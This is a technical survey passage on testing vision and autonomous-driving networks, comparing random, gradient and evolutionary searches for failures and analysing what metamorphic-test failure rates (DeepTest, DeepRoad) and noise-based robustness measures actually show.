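Experiments often give each method the same number of steps, although a gradient step can take many times more computation than a random draw. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared searches over the six parameters that set a rendered object's position and orientation. The goal was to make a classifier give each of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, a particular wrong label.

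Every search started from the best pose in an initial random sample and then had 100 steps. Random search reached the chosen label in 78% of attempts. Gradient descent with finite differences reached it in 92%, and with higher confidence. (These are medians over all pairs of object and label.)

The gradient search rendered far more pictures than random search to reach its 92%. Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its sine and cosine, which gave the gradient search nine parameters. At each step, it rendered the object with each parameter slightly above and slightly below its current value, so a step took 18 pictures and the whole search took 1,800. Random search rendered only 100 new pictures. It might have matched the 92% with 1,800, so the experiment does not establish that finite differences are more efficient.

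A differentiable renderer avoids the extra pictures, but in this study it reached the target label in 32% of attempts. Its lighting and image quality differed from the ordinary renderer's, so this figure is not directly comparable with the other two. Alcorn and colleagues also found that its gradients were noisy and that it was several orders of magnitude slower. This early renderer approximated the derivatives at edges, and a newer one might do much better.

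Gradients could help only because the team was looking for a specific wrong label. The classifier recognised a typical object in only 3.1% of random poses, so a tester looking for any failure would nearly always find one on the first random draw.

### When a gradient repays its cost

A simple calculation connects these results. Suppose a share v of the allowed changes to a seed causes a failure. Random search then needs 1/v runs on average to find one. Suppose also that a gradient search takes s steps, that each step costs as much as c runs, and that the search reaches a failure from a share b of starting points. With fresh starts after each unsuccessful climb, it needs s·c/b runs on average. It is cheaper than random search when

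b/v > s·c

In words, the starting points that lead to a failure must outnumber the failures themselves by more than the cost of one climb.

On CIFAR-10, a random rotation and shift led to a wrong label 39% of the time. Even if every climb succeeded, b/v would be only about 2.6, while 200 gradient steps take as much compute as about 400 runs. A gradient search of that length therefore could not beat random sampling on an image with this average failure share. Some images are harder to break. If every image failed on 39% of draws, less than 1% of images would still be labeled correctly after ten draws, but 20% were. On the harder images v is small, so a gradient search could have beaten random sampling, but it got stuck.

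For small pixel distortions, v is tiny. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, picking the best of 140 random distortions made the network misclassify about 2.5% of the images it had classified correctly. One gradient step, which takes about as much compute as two runs of the network, made it misclassify about 40% of them.

Adding parameters often lowers v and can raise c, the compute needed for a gradient step. Backpropagation takes about as much compute as two runs whether there are six parameters or 100,000, but two-sided finite differences take two runs per parameter. More parameters therefore favour backpropagation, as long as climbs still find failures.

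The smoothness of the loss and the size of the allowed change determine b. Within a small pixel budget, the network is nearly linear and most gradient climbs increase the loss. Across 60° of rotation, the loss rises and falls many times, so most climbs stop at a low local maximum. Jain and colleagues' results fit this account, since trying a few evenly spaced rotations lowered their classifiers' accuracy more than gradient attacks did.

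When the simulator is slow, search methods should be compared by the number of simulator runs they use. The gradient search for painted rectangles used 61 in total, because its thousand steps ran on recordings. This low count is largely due to the image model, which takes little compute and could also be used in a black-box search.

A test that varies the hour, the rain and the position of one parked car has few parameters and allows large changes. The calculation suggests starting with evenly spread samples and using local search only to refine the worst of them. None of these experiments tested exactly this approach on a steering network. The closest is the painted-rectangle experiment, where gradient search had only a small lead with one black rectangle and four parameters.

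### Traffic as a counterexample

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) is a clear counterexample to the rule these results might suggest, that gradients suit pixels and sampling suits scene parameters. Its search makes other vehicles drive in ways that cause a collision with the car under test. The parameters are all scene parameters with a plain meaning, namely the steering and acceleration of each vehicle at each of 80 time steps. One vehicle therefore has 160 parameters, and four have 640.

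The car under test drives in closed loop, so it can react. KING minimises the car's average distance to the nearest vehicle, with penalties if the other vehicles leave the road or come too close to each other. It computes the gradient from a simple formula for how a vehicle moves when it steers and accelerates. It leaves out the part of the gradient that would pass through the image and the driving network and account for how the car under test responds.

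Hanselmann and colleagues gave every method 180 seconds on the same graphics card for each of 80 routes, with one, two or four other vehicles. This is fairer than giving each the same number of steps. A collision counted only if the other vehicles stayed on the road and did not hit each other. One of the baselines, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary method that adapts the shape of its sampling distribution.

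| Search | Routes with a collision | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 1.73 |
| CMA-ES | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| Complete gradient | 75.8% | 3.27 |
| KING's partial gradient | 82.5% | 1.90 |

Both gradient searches outperformed every black-box method. KING's gradient is less accurate than the complete gradient, but it performed better because each step took less time, allowing about 95 steps in 180 seconds instead of 55. A method that estimated gradients from extra simulations needed 4.43 seconds per step and caused collisions on only 29.6% of routes.

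KING fits the calculation in its compute requirements and smoothness. A slight change in a vehicle's acceleration shifts its position slightly at every later moment, so the distance between the cars changes smoothly. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much gradient search helps. Random search succeeded on two thirds of the routes despite having at least 160 parameters, presumably because a nearby vehicle can cause a collision in many ways and v stays fairly large. KING's lead over the best black-box method was also widest with one vehicle, at 19 percentage points, compared with 10 points with four.

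KING's advantage was mostly on difficult routes. It took 7.8 seconds on average to reach a 50% collision rate, against 8.2 for CMA-ES and 9.7 for random search. Random search and CMA-ES reached that rate slightly faster than KING with a single vehicle, but with four vehicles KING took 6.4 seconds and CMA-ES 9.4.

The driving network in this comparison received an overhead map showing each vehicle's exact position. Because KING does not need a gradient through the image, Hanselmann and colleagues could also apply it to TransFuser, which uses a camera and a laser scanner in CARLA. With four vehicles, KING also caused collisions in about 80% of scenarios with TransFuser, but the team did not repeat the full comparison with black-box methods.

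Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues found that gradients helped very little when they moved objects in a reconstructed scene. Like KING, they searched over positions, but their gradient passed through the rendered image and the steering network, where a small movement could change the result abruptly. KING takes its gradient from the distance between the vehicles, so it can find situations in which the car fails to avoid a collision, but its gradient doesn't help find object positions that make the network misread the image.

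## What the failure rate of a metamorphic test measures

Studies that compare search methods measure how quickly each one finds a failure. Metamorphic testing papers usually report how many changed images a network got wrong instead. The best-known counts for steering networks come from DeepTest and DeepRoad. Such a count depends on the rule for calling an output wrong, which images the testers generated, and whether a search picked them.

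### DeepTest's changes and its three networks

Tian and colleagues tested three entries from the Udacity contest. Epoch predicts the steering angle from a single frame. Chauffeur extracts features from each frame, then uses a second network to predict the angle from the features of the last 100 frames. Rambo combines three networks that take the differences between consecutive frames as input.

The team applied seven simple changes to 1,000 seed images at ten settings each, producing 70,000 changed images. They also layered Photoshop filters over frames to imitate fog and rain, and ran a guided search that combines several changes. The table lists each change's settings and its error count at the thresholds the team used for its headline total.

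| Change | Settings | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | ten filters | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Brightness | +10 to +100 | 97 | 32 | 15 |
| Contrast | 1.2 to 3 times | 31 | 12 | – |
| Rotation | 3° to 30° | – | 13 | – |
| Scaling | 1.5 to 6 times | – | 10 | – |
| Shear | −0.1 to −1.0 | – | – | 23 |
| Shift | 10 to 100 pixels, right and down | 21 | 35 | – |
| Rain | Photoshop effect | 650 | 64 | 27 |
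| Fog | Photoshop effect | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Guided search | combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Rambo in fog accounts for 65% of the 6,339 errors. This may be because a layer of fog that stays the same from frame to frame would shrink the differences between frames that Rambo uses. The team inspected the images by eye and judged 130 of the errors to be false alarms.

Scaling caused no errors in Chauffeur, but it hardly changed Chauffeur's input. In the code that Tian and colleagues released, the scaling step enlarges the whole frame, and Chauffeur then shrinks every frame to its own input size. Ten thousand near-copies of the seeds add easy passes to the test set, which lowers any failure rate computed over it.

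### A tolerance that widens with the network's error

DeepTest accepts the angle θ_t on a changed image if

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ·MSE_orig

where θ̂ is the human driver's angle on the seed, MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on unchanged images, and λ is a number the tester chooses. Taking square roots gives the largest error that passes:

|θ̂ − θ_t| ≤ √λ·RMSE_orig

The paper lists mean squared errors of 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. These are almost certainly root mean squared errors, because the released code takes a square root and prints the result as "mse". Luu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems*, measured a root mean squared error of 0.092 for Chauffeur. If 0.06 were a squared error, its root would be 0.24, worse than the 0.19 that Du and colleagues judged little better than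 always predicting zero.

With λ = 5, the allowed error is therefore √5 × 0.06 = 0.134 for Chauffeur and √5 × 0.10 = 0.224 for Epoch. According to the paper, 1 stands for 25°, so these tolerances are 3.4° and 5.6°. But the unit in the code seems to be radians. The code reads the steering wheel's angle from the recording without rescaling it, and a field of the same name in ROS's *SteeringReport*, a robotics message format, gives that angle in radians. The tolerances would then be 7.7° and 12.8° of steering-wheel turn. The team may also have put the printed values into the rule as if they were already squared, which would give 13.7° and 17.7° on the 25° scale.

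Epoch gets the wider tolerance under every interpretation. With the 25° scale and the root values, an output 4.5° away from the human's angle is an error for Chauffeur but a pass for Epoch. The counts therefore can't show which network handles rain or blur better. A network's failure count can also rise when the network improves. When Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images, its error on unchanged images fell from 0.10 to 0.09, which narrows its tolerance from 5.6° to 5.0°. A changed image with an error of 5.3° would pass before retraining and fail afterwards, even if the network's output on it stayed the same.

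The rule also differs from the metamorphic relation |f(T_t(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε because it compares the new output with the human's angle instead of with f(x). Suppose the human drove straight and Chauffeur's output moves from 3° left to 3° right when the image gets brighter. The output has changed by 6°, but the test passes because the new output is within 3.4° of the human's angle. An image can also fail because the network was already wrong on the seed. If a network's errors follow a normal distribution, 32% of unchanged images violate the rule at λ = 1, and 2.5% do at λ = 5. This was probably a minor problem, since the team reports an average error of 0.035 on the seeds of violating images and 0.41 after the change.

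### How the thresholds move the count

For some changes, such as a large rotation, the correct steering angle may change too. DeepTest therefore keeps a setting of a simple change only if the network's average error at that setting stays close to its error on unchanged images. The paper calls the permitted difference ε, but this report calls it η to distinguish it from the tolerance on the angle.

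If a network fails on nearly every frame at a brightness of +100, its average error at that setting is high, so this filter discards the setting along with all its failures. A dash in the table can therefore mean either that the network never failed or that it failed so badly that the filter discarded every setting.

The next table shows how λ affects the count for all three networks, with η = 0.03 for the simple changes. The filter doesn't apply to the other columns.

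| λ | Chauffeur's tolerance (25° scale) | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 2.1° | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 3 | 2.6° | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 3.4° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 4.7° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

(The paper's text swaps the figures for fog and rain at λ = 5, but the counts for the separate networks add up to the ones given here.)

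Raising λ from 1 to 10 widens the tolerance by a factor of about three and removes all but three of the 23,391 errors from simple changes, while almost a third of the fog errors remain. Simple changes therefore look far more dangerous than fog at λ = 1 and nearly harmless at λ = 10. The filter also affects the error count. At λ = 5, simple changes produce 95 errors with η = 0.01 and 641 with η = 0.05.

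### Snow and rain from DeepRoad

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that DeepTest's fog looks like smoke and its rain like a set of drawn lines. They trained the image translator UNIT on sunny Udacity frames and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from online videos. UNIT doesn't need paired images of the same road in different weather. One encoder turns each sunny image into a list of numbers, another does the same for snowy images, and training pushes both towards a shared code. During training, another network tries to tell generated images from real ones, and an image translated to snow and back should match the original. To add snow, the program encodes a sunny frame and decodes it with the generator for snowy images.

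DeepRoad counts a failure when a network's predicted steering angles for the original and translated frames differ by more than a fixed number of degrees. It doesn't need a human driver's steering angle for comparison, and it applies the same tolerance to all networks.

| Weather and network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
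| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Every rainy image that changed Autumn's steering angle by more than 10° also changed it by more than 40°. That looks more like a collapse of the network's output than a graded reaction to rain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn performs poorly because it uses no history. Another possible cause is that Autumn works from optical flow. If UNIT draws snow or rain slightly differently in each frame, the optical flow may register the differences as motion.

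Zhang and colleagues propose using such counts to measure robustness. Rwightman fails least often at every threshold, but its lead depends heavily on the weather. At the 10° threshold, Chauffeur fails about 14 times as often as Rwightman in snow but only 8% more often in rain.

### Two failure rates behind one count

Let a(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn transformation of seed x violates the relation. The failure rate

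A = P[|f(T_t(x)) − f(x)| > ε]

is the average of a(x) over randomly drawn seeds. A seed with any violation in S contributes a(x), which is at most 1, to the sum for A and exactly 1 to the sum for W, while other seeds contribute nothing to either. That is why A cannot exceed W, provided that the tester draws the transformations from S. If W covers brightness changes up to ±50 but the random tests go up to ±100, A can be the larger of the two.

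The same reasoning gives

A = W × (average of a(x) among seeds with a violation)

Measuring A gives only the product. Suppose a tester measures A on 1,000 seeds and gets 2%. The table shows three networks that would all give this result and, for each network, the share of seeds with at least one failure after several random draws per seed.

| | Every seed fails on 2% of transformations | 200 seeds fail on 10% | 20 seeds always fail |
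|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| W | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| Seeds exposed by 10 draws each | 18.3% | 13.0% | 2% |
| Seeds exposed by 100 draws each | 86.7% | 20.0% | 2% |

The 86.7% is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰. These networks need different repairs. If 20 seeds always fail, an engineer can look for what those frames have in common, perhaps a particular bend. If every seed fails on a few transformations, the problem probably lies in the transformations, for instance in a narrow band of brightness.

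A tester can tell these cases apart with little extra testing by rerunning each failed seed with a few dozen new random transformations. The share of these new tests that fail, r, would be about 2%, 10% and 100% for the three networks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, W is at least A/r, which gives 100%, 20% and 2%, equal to W in all three cases. If a(x) varies among the vulnerable seeds, A/r is lower than W, and it can be much lower if, for example, ten seeds always fail and hundreds of others rarely do.

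DeepTest's published totals don't settle this. Chauffeur made 97 errors under changes of brightness. If these come from 1,000 seeds at ten settings each, the failure rate is about 1%. The errors could belong to as few as ten seeds or as many as 97, so W could be between 1% and 9.7% for these ten settings and DeepTest's rule.

DeepRoad makes one snowy and one rainy image per frame. For snow alone, A and W are equal because there is only one transformation to draw. When snow and rain are both included, A and W differ. The paper doesn't give the number of frames behind each count, but its two Udacity recordings contain 20,826. If every count covers all of them, Chauffeur fails at 10° on 23.2% of snowy frames and 3.4% of rainy ones. W is then between 23.2% and 26.6%, depending on how far the two sets of failures overlap. A depends on the assumed climate. It is 13.3% if snow and rain are equally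 likely, and 4.4% if snow makes up one test in 20.

### The same networks in a different order

Luu and colleagues tested Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn by pasting a car into 5,615 Udacity frames and varying its position, its colour or the weather. They compared the network's steering angles for two altered images, such as one with a red car and one with a blue car in the same place. For position, they counted a failure if the network steered further towards the car's side than it did with the car in the centre. The rates below use a tolerance of about 2°, again assuming that a steering value of 1 means 25°. Each rate is the number of failures on straight roads divided by the total number of frames.

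| Change | Chauffeur | Rambo | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car becomes blue or grey | 18.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Car 200 pixels left of centre | 6.5% | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Car 400 pixels right of centre | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Snow added to a scene with a car | 35.8% | 15.0% | 1.7% |

Autumn is the worst of the three when the car is 200 pixels to the left and the best when it is 400 pixels to the right. An average over all positions would hide this, and its value would depend on how many positions of each kind the tester included.

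With a tolerance of zero, the failure rates for a change of colour are 75.9% for Chauffeur and 75.8% for Rambo. Since 24.1% of the frames show curves, Chauffeur failed on every straight frame. Two different images hardly ever produce exactly the same angle, so almost any network would fail at zero tolerance. But at a tolerance of 2°, Chauffeur's rate is nearly 200 times Rambo's.

### What random tests can guarantee

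As with random sampling of scenes, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − A)ⁿ. If every test passes, setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit for A of about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 1,000 passing tests, that limit is about 0.3%.

Random tests provide almost no information about W. If every seed fails on one transformation in a million, W is 100%, yet 1,000 random tests will find no failure 99.9% of the time. In Julian and colleagues' study, for example, a taxiing aircraft passed every ordinary simulation but failed when a search chose the disturbances. Sampling can bound W only if the tester checks all of S for each seed, as with DeepTest's ten brightness levels. If 1,000 random seeds pass at all ten levels, W for those levels is probably below 0.3%.

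The tests must also be independent. DeepTest describes its 1,000 seeds as randomly picked, but the released code for Chauffeur takes 1,000 consecutive frames from a single recording, which is 50 seconds of driving at 20 frames a second. If those frames amount to only 20 distinct views of the road, 1,000 tests without a failure would put an upper limit of about 14% on A, not 0.3%.

When some tests do fail, a tester can estimate A with a known margin. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which concerns the curve that gives, for every value, the share of results at or below it. To get the whole curve right to within d with confidence 1 − β, a tester needs

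N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2d²)

independent runs. For d = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this is 7.60/0.02 = 380.05, so 381 runs.

They applied this to a simulated Cessna with a version of TaxiNet and random noise on its camera image. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and taxied 100 metres, after which it had to be within 1 metre of the line in at least 90% of runs. It failed this requirement in a test of 381 runs, which took two hours. The limit would have had to be 1.9 metres to cover 90% of the runs.

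The estimated curve may be off by 10 percentage points, so when 90% of the sampled runs stay inside the limit, the guarantee covers only 80% of all runs. With this margin, guaranteeing 90% requires all 381 sampled runs to stay inside. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point takes 38,005 runs, or about 200 hours.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also use a method that takes the largest deviation in the sample as the new limit. Their formula requires 126 runs, and the resulting limit was 2.25 metres. This guarantees only, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 90% of further runs will stay within the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover how far the aircraft could stray in the worst case.

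For a steering network, the inequality would solve part of the problem with thresholds. A tester who records |f(T_t(x)) − f(x)| for 381 random tests can estimate A to within 10 percentage points for every tolerance ε at once, so readers can apply their own tolerance. These estimates still hold only for the distribution of seeds and transformations that the tester sampled.

### When a search chooses the tests

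A metamorphic test measures average behaviour only if the tester picks seeds and transformations at random. The simplest departure from this is worst-of-k, where the tester draws k transformations of each seed and keeps the worst. The expected failure rate is then the average of 1 − (1 − a(x))ᵏ over seeds, which equals A for k = 1 and rises towards W as k grows. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier failed about twice as often with ten draws as with one, so a worst-of-k rate should be reported with its k. DeepXplore searches for a disagreement from each seed, so its shares of seeds with a disagreement don't estimate A either.

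DeepTest's guided search selects images by neuron coverage. It applies two randomly chosen changes to an image, favoring changes that worked before. If the result activates new neurons, the search saves it and later uses it as a starting point, so changes accumulate. In the released code for Chauffeur, the second change overwrites the first, so each step adds only one. From 100 seeds, the search made 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. For Chauffeur, the 254 images covered 88% of the neurons in the part that extracts features, while 7,000 unguided images covered 75%.

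At λ = 5, 35% of the guided images violated the rule for Chauffeur, 29% for Epoch and 77% for Rambo. None of these is a failure rate in the sense of A. The program kept only images that activated new neurons, so it could keep a foggy frame early in a run but reject the same frame later. The guided and simple tests also allow different changes. The guided code for Chauffeur shifts brightness by about 20 levels up or down, while the simple tests only brighten, by up to 100. The percentages don't estimate W either, because they count images rather than seeds and the search didn't target violations.

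*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoMEGA, a tool that searches for violations by pairing driving scenarios with changes to them, such as added fog. It scores each pair by how badly the car breaks the metamorphic relation, for example by failing to slow down when visibility drops. It evolves scenarios and changes separately and rates each by how well it works with the other. In the CARLA simulator, CoCoMEGA found more severe and more varied violations by the driving system InterFuser than the baseline methods did, and experts judged that most of them were real safety risks.

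Yousefizadeh and colleagues say their aim is not to measure a failure rate, which they assign to reliability testing. A search's violation rate can be far from both A and W. Suppose every seed fails on 2% of transformations. A search runs 50 random tests, finds one failure, and then tests 450 small variations of it, of which 360 also fail. Its violation rate is 72%, although A is 2% and W is 100%. If instead 20 seeds in 1,000 always fail, the same search could hit one of them and have a violation rate of 72% or more, although W is 2%. Smaller variations would stay closer to the known failure and raise the rate further. The 72% mainly reflects how the search uses its runs after finding the first failure.

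What a failure rate measures also depends on whether the search chooses the seeds. If the seeds are random and the search varies only the transformation, the share of seeds on which it succeeds estimates a lower bound on W. Success on 60 of 100 random seeds puts W above 50% with 95% confidence. CoCoMEGA evolves the scenarios as well, so its successes show that vulnerable scenarios exist but not how common they are.

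A tester who wants both rates can split the budget. Applying one random transformation to each of 2,000 random seeds estimates A to within about two percentage points. A separate search on 100 other random seeds gives the lower bound on W. Pooling the two sets of results would spoil both estimates.

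## How failure rates relate to adversarial robustness

A seed's adversarial robustness is the distance d to the nearest image on which the steering angle differs from the seed's by more than ε. The worst-case failure rate W for a pixel budget B is the share of seeds whose d is at most B. Under random pixel noise, d is closely linked to the failure rate A, and for a linear network either one determines the other. The two are not linked under changes of brightness, rain or object position.

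### A linear network in Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise of size σ adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, which separates two labels by a flat boundary. If the seed lies a distance d from the boundary, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, so a noisy image gets the wrong label with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Solving for d gives

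d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate μ below one half, so the minus sign makes d positive. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the nearest error is at distance d = 0.23.

A steering network can err to the left or to the right, so it has a boundary on each side of the seed. Let f be linear with weights w. Noise δ changes the angle by w·δ, which is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The test fails when this change exceeds ε in either direction, which happens with probability

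μ = 2Φ(−ε/(σ‖w‖₂))

The shortest way to change the angle by ε is to move along w, where each unit of distance changes it by ‖w‖₂. The nearest failure is therefore at d = ε/‖w‖₂, and substituting this into the equation for μ gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ/2)

The tolerance and the weights have dropped out, so a tester who has measured μ doesn't need to know either.

For a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, with its 39,600 values, take μ = 1% and σ = 0.1. The nearest failure is then 0.1 × 2.58 ≈ 0.26 away. A typical noisy image is much further from the seed, at σ√39,600 ≈ 19.9. So 99% of the images at a distance of about 19.9 pass the test, and yet there is a failure 77 times closer. The noise moves a typical pixel value by about 25 grey levels, while the nearest failure takes an average change of about a third of a level. (A camera image cannot store a third of a grey level. If the weights are all of similar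 size, changing a third of the values by one whole level has the same effect on the angle.)

In this model, every seed has the same μ and d. A is 1%, and W jumps from 0% to 100% when the ℓ2 budget reaches 0.26.

The noise result does not determine the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest failure, which most pixel attacks use. That distance is ε divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The sum equals ‖w‖₂ if one pixel value carries all the weight, and is 199 times larger if all the weights have the same size. With the same 1% failure rate, the nearest failure could therefore be anywhere from a third of a grey level to 66 grey levels away.

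### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

Real networks are not linear. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no assumption about the network, because it is a theorem about regions of space. In the form that Ford and colleagues use, it concerns all the noisy copies of one image. If a share μ of them are errors, with μ below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

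The two sides of the inequality are equal when the errors fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. An error can be a wrong label or a steering change larger than ε. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of a failure for any network. For the linear steering network, the median distance to a failure is 0.19, slightly below this limit because the steering can change by more than ε in either direction.

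The theorem covers distances from the noisy images, though, while an attacker usually starts from the clean one. Suppose a network fails on every image more than 20.06 from the seed and on no others. The noisy images' distances from the seed cluster around 19.90, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of them fail. The median noisy image is about 0.16 from a failure, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 20.06 from one. A failure rate in noise therefore can't prove that the clean image has a close adversarial example unless the boundary is also roughly flat, which should be tested on actual networks.

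### Tests on image classifiers

Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies get a wrong label, then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to look for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. They did this for ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, which uses images that a gradient attack has altered. Most results were close to the linear formula's predictions. The adversarially trained network's results differed most, with its nearest errors further away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so all these distances are upper limits.

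The formula can be further off for single images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle error.

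Ford and colleagues also checked the isoperimetric bound by running 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies per image. For all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error was close to the largest that the bound allows, given the network's error rate in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased this distance mainly by lowering that error rate.

Under the bound, the error rate in noise of σ = 0.6 must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error can be more than 5 away. By the 3/n rule for random tests, confirming such a rate would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ tests without a failure.

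A failure rate in noise is more useful as a check on an attack. Several published defences for ImageNet had seemed robust only because they left the attack without a usable gradient, and Ford and colleagues found that none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The steering formula allows a similar check. A tester can measure μ in noise, compute d and then run PGD. If PGD finds no failure even at several times d, either the attack is not working or the network is far from linear. The first explanation is easier to rule out, so it makes sense to try a better attack first. Ford and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results don't show how closely steering networks follow the formula.

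### Brightness, rain and object position

The derivation relies on noise that is equally strong in all 39,600 directions. With such noise, the spread of the steering angle depends on the length of the whole gradient, which also determines the distance to the nearest failure. But changing the brightness moves the image along a single line, and rain with a chosen density and slant, or a parked car with a chosen position, adds only a few more directions.

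For small changes, the renderer's derivative J turns a list q of parameter changes into an image change Jq. If the entries of q are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the angle predicted by a linear network with weights w changes with standard deviation σ‖Jᵀw‖₂. If a test fails when the angle changes by more than ε, the failure rate determines ε/‖Jᵀw‖₂, a distance in the space of scene parameters. The pixel distance, ε/‖w‖₂, also depends on the part of w that Jᵀ removes, which no number of tests over q can measure.

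A network can have a lower failure rate than another and still be easier to attack, as the two linear networks from the discussion of renderers show. The first has weights of ±0.01 and ignores brightness, while the second has weights of +0.0001 throughout. With a tolerance of 0.5° and brightness changes drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, the first network never fails, but a pixel attack can break it by changing each value by only 0.3 grey levels. The second fails on 37% of the draws, but a pixel attack on it needs 32 grey levels per value.

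A brightness failure sets an upper limit on d, the distance from the original image to the nearest failing one, because the changed image is a failure. For the second network this limit is an ℓ2 distance of about 25, which is too large to be informative for most networks. Passing tests set no lower limit on d.

The large gap between the distance to a typical draw and the distance to the nearest failure also depends on the number of dimensions. With six normally distributed parameters, a typical draw is about 2.4σ from the seed. If a linear network fails on 1% of the draws, its nearest failure in parameter space is 2.6σ away, slightly further than a typical draw. In pixel space, the nearest failure was 77 times closer than a typical draw.

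In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a program that draws a curve from a list of parameters, so the true label is always known. They trained a network on 66 million of these 60-by-60-pixel pictures to recognise whether the curve crosses itself, and it was right on 98.75% of new pictures. A gradient attack on the curve's parameters, with the true label recomputed after each change, lowered accuracy to 94.8% at its most damaging strength. An attack on the pixels at an ℓ2 distance of 0.15, which is barely visible to a person, lowered accuracy to 12.86%. So even a worst-case search over the parameters that generate a scene can reveal very little about pixel attacks. Adding pixel noise to the training images removed over 90% of the pixel attack's effect, which fits the link between noise and pixel distance.

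Ford and colleagues found an opposite case, involving pixel noise itself, in a digit-recognition network whose adversarial training had made it robust to small ℓ∞ changes. In Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. With "pepper" noise, which turned random pixels black or white at a rate of 0.2, it scored 27.5% against 81.4%. This is probably because the network had learned to round each pixel value to black or white. If it rounds at the midpoint, a change of up to 0.3 to a black pixel has no effect, but Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels past the midpoint. Rounding is highly nonlinear, so the formula does not hold here.

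### Measures between the average and the worst

Several researchers have proposed measures that lie between A and W. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a family of norms. If e is the error after a random change, the measure is

M_q = (average of e^q)^(1/q)

At q = 1, M_q is the ordinary average of the errors. As q grows, the largest errors dominate, and in the limit M_q is the largest error.

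*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead counts a seed as robust if a random change to it causes a failure with probability at most ρ, a small tolerance. Setting ρ to zero gives W, except that it misses failures that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. The three invented networks all had A = 2%. In the first, every seed failed on 2% of changes. In the second, 200 of the 1,000 seeds failed on 10% of changes, and in the third, 20 seeds failed on every change. With ρ = 5%, the shares of seeds that aren't robust are 0%, 20% and 2%, respectively.

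When the error is a number, the corresponding measure is a quantile, the smallest value that at most a share ρ of the changes exceed. Robey and colleagues instead train their networks to minimise the average error over the worst share ρ of the changes, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. This average is never lower than the quantile and is easier to minimise.

Suppose two steering networks each receive the same ten random changes to one seed, and their angles move by these amounts, sorted by size:

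- First network: 0.5°, 0.5°, 0.5°, 1°, 1°, 1°, 1°, 1.5°, 2°, 9°
- Second network: 2°, 2°, 2°, 2°, 3°, 3°, 3°, 3°, 4°, 4°

| Measure | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 1.8° | 2.8° |
| q = 2 | 3.0° | 2.9° |
| q = 10 | 7.1° | 3.4° |
| Quantile, ignoring the worst 20% | 1.5° | 3° |
| Average of the worst 20% | 5.5° | 4° |
| Largest | 9° | 4° |

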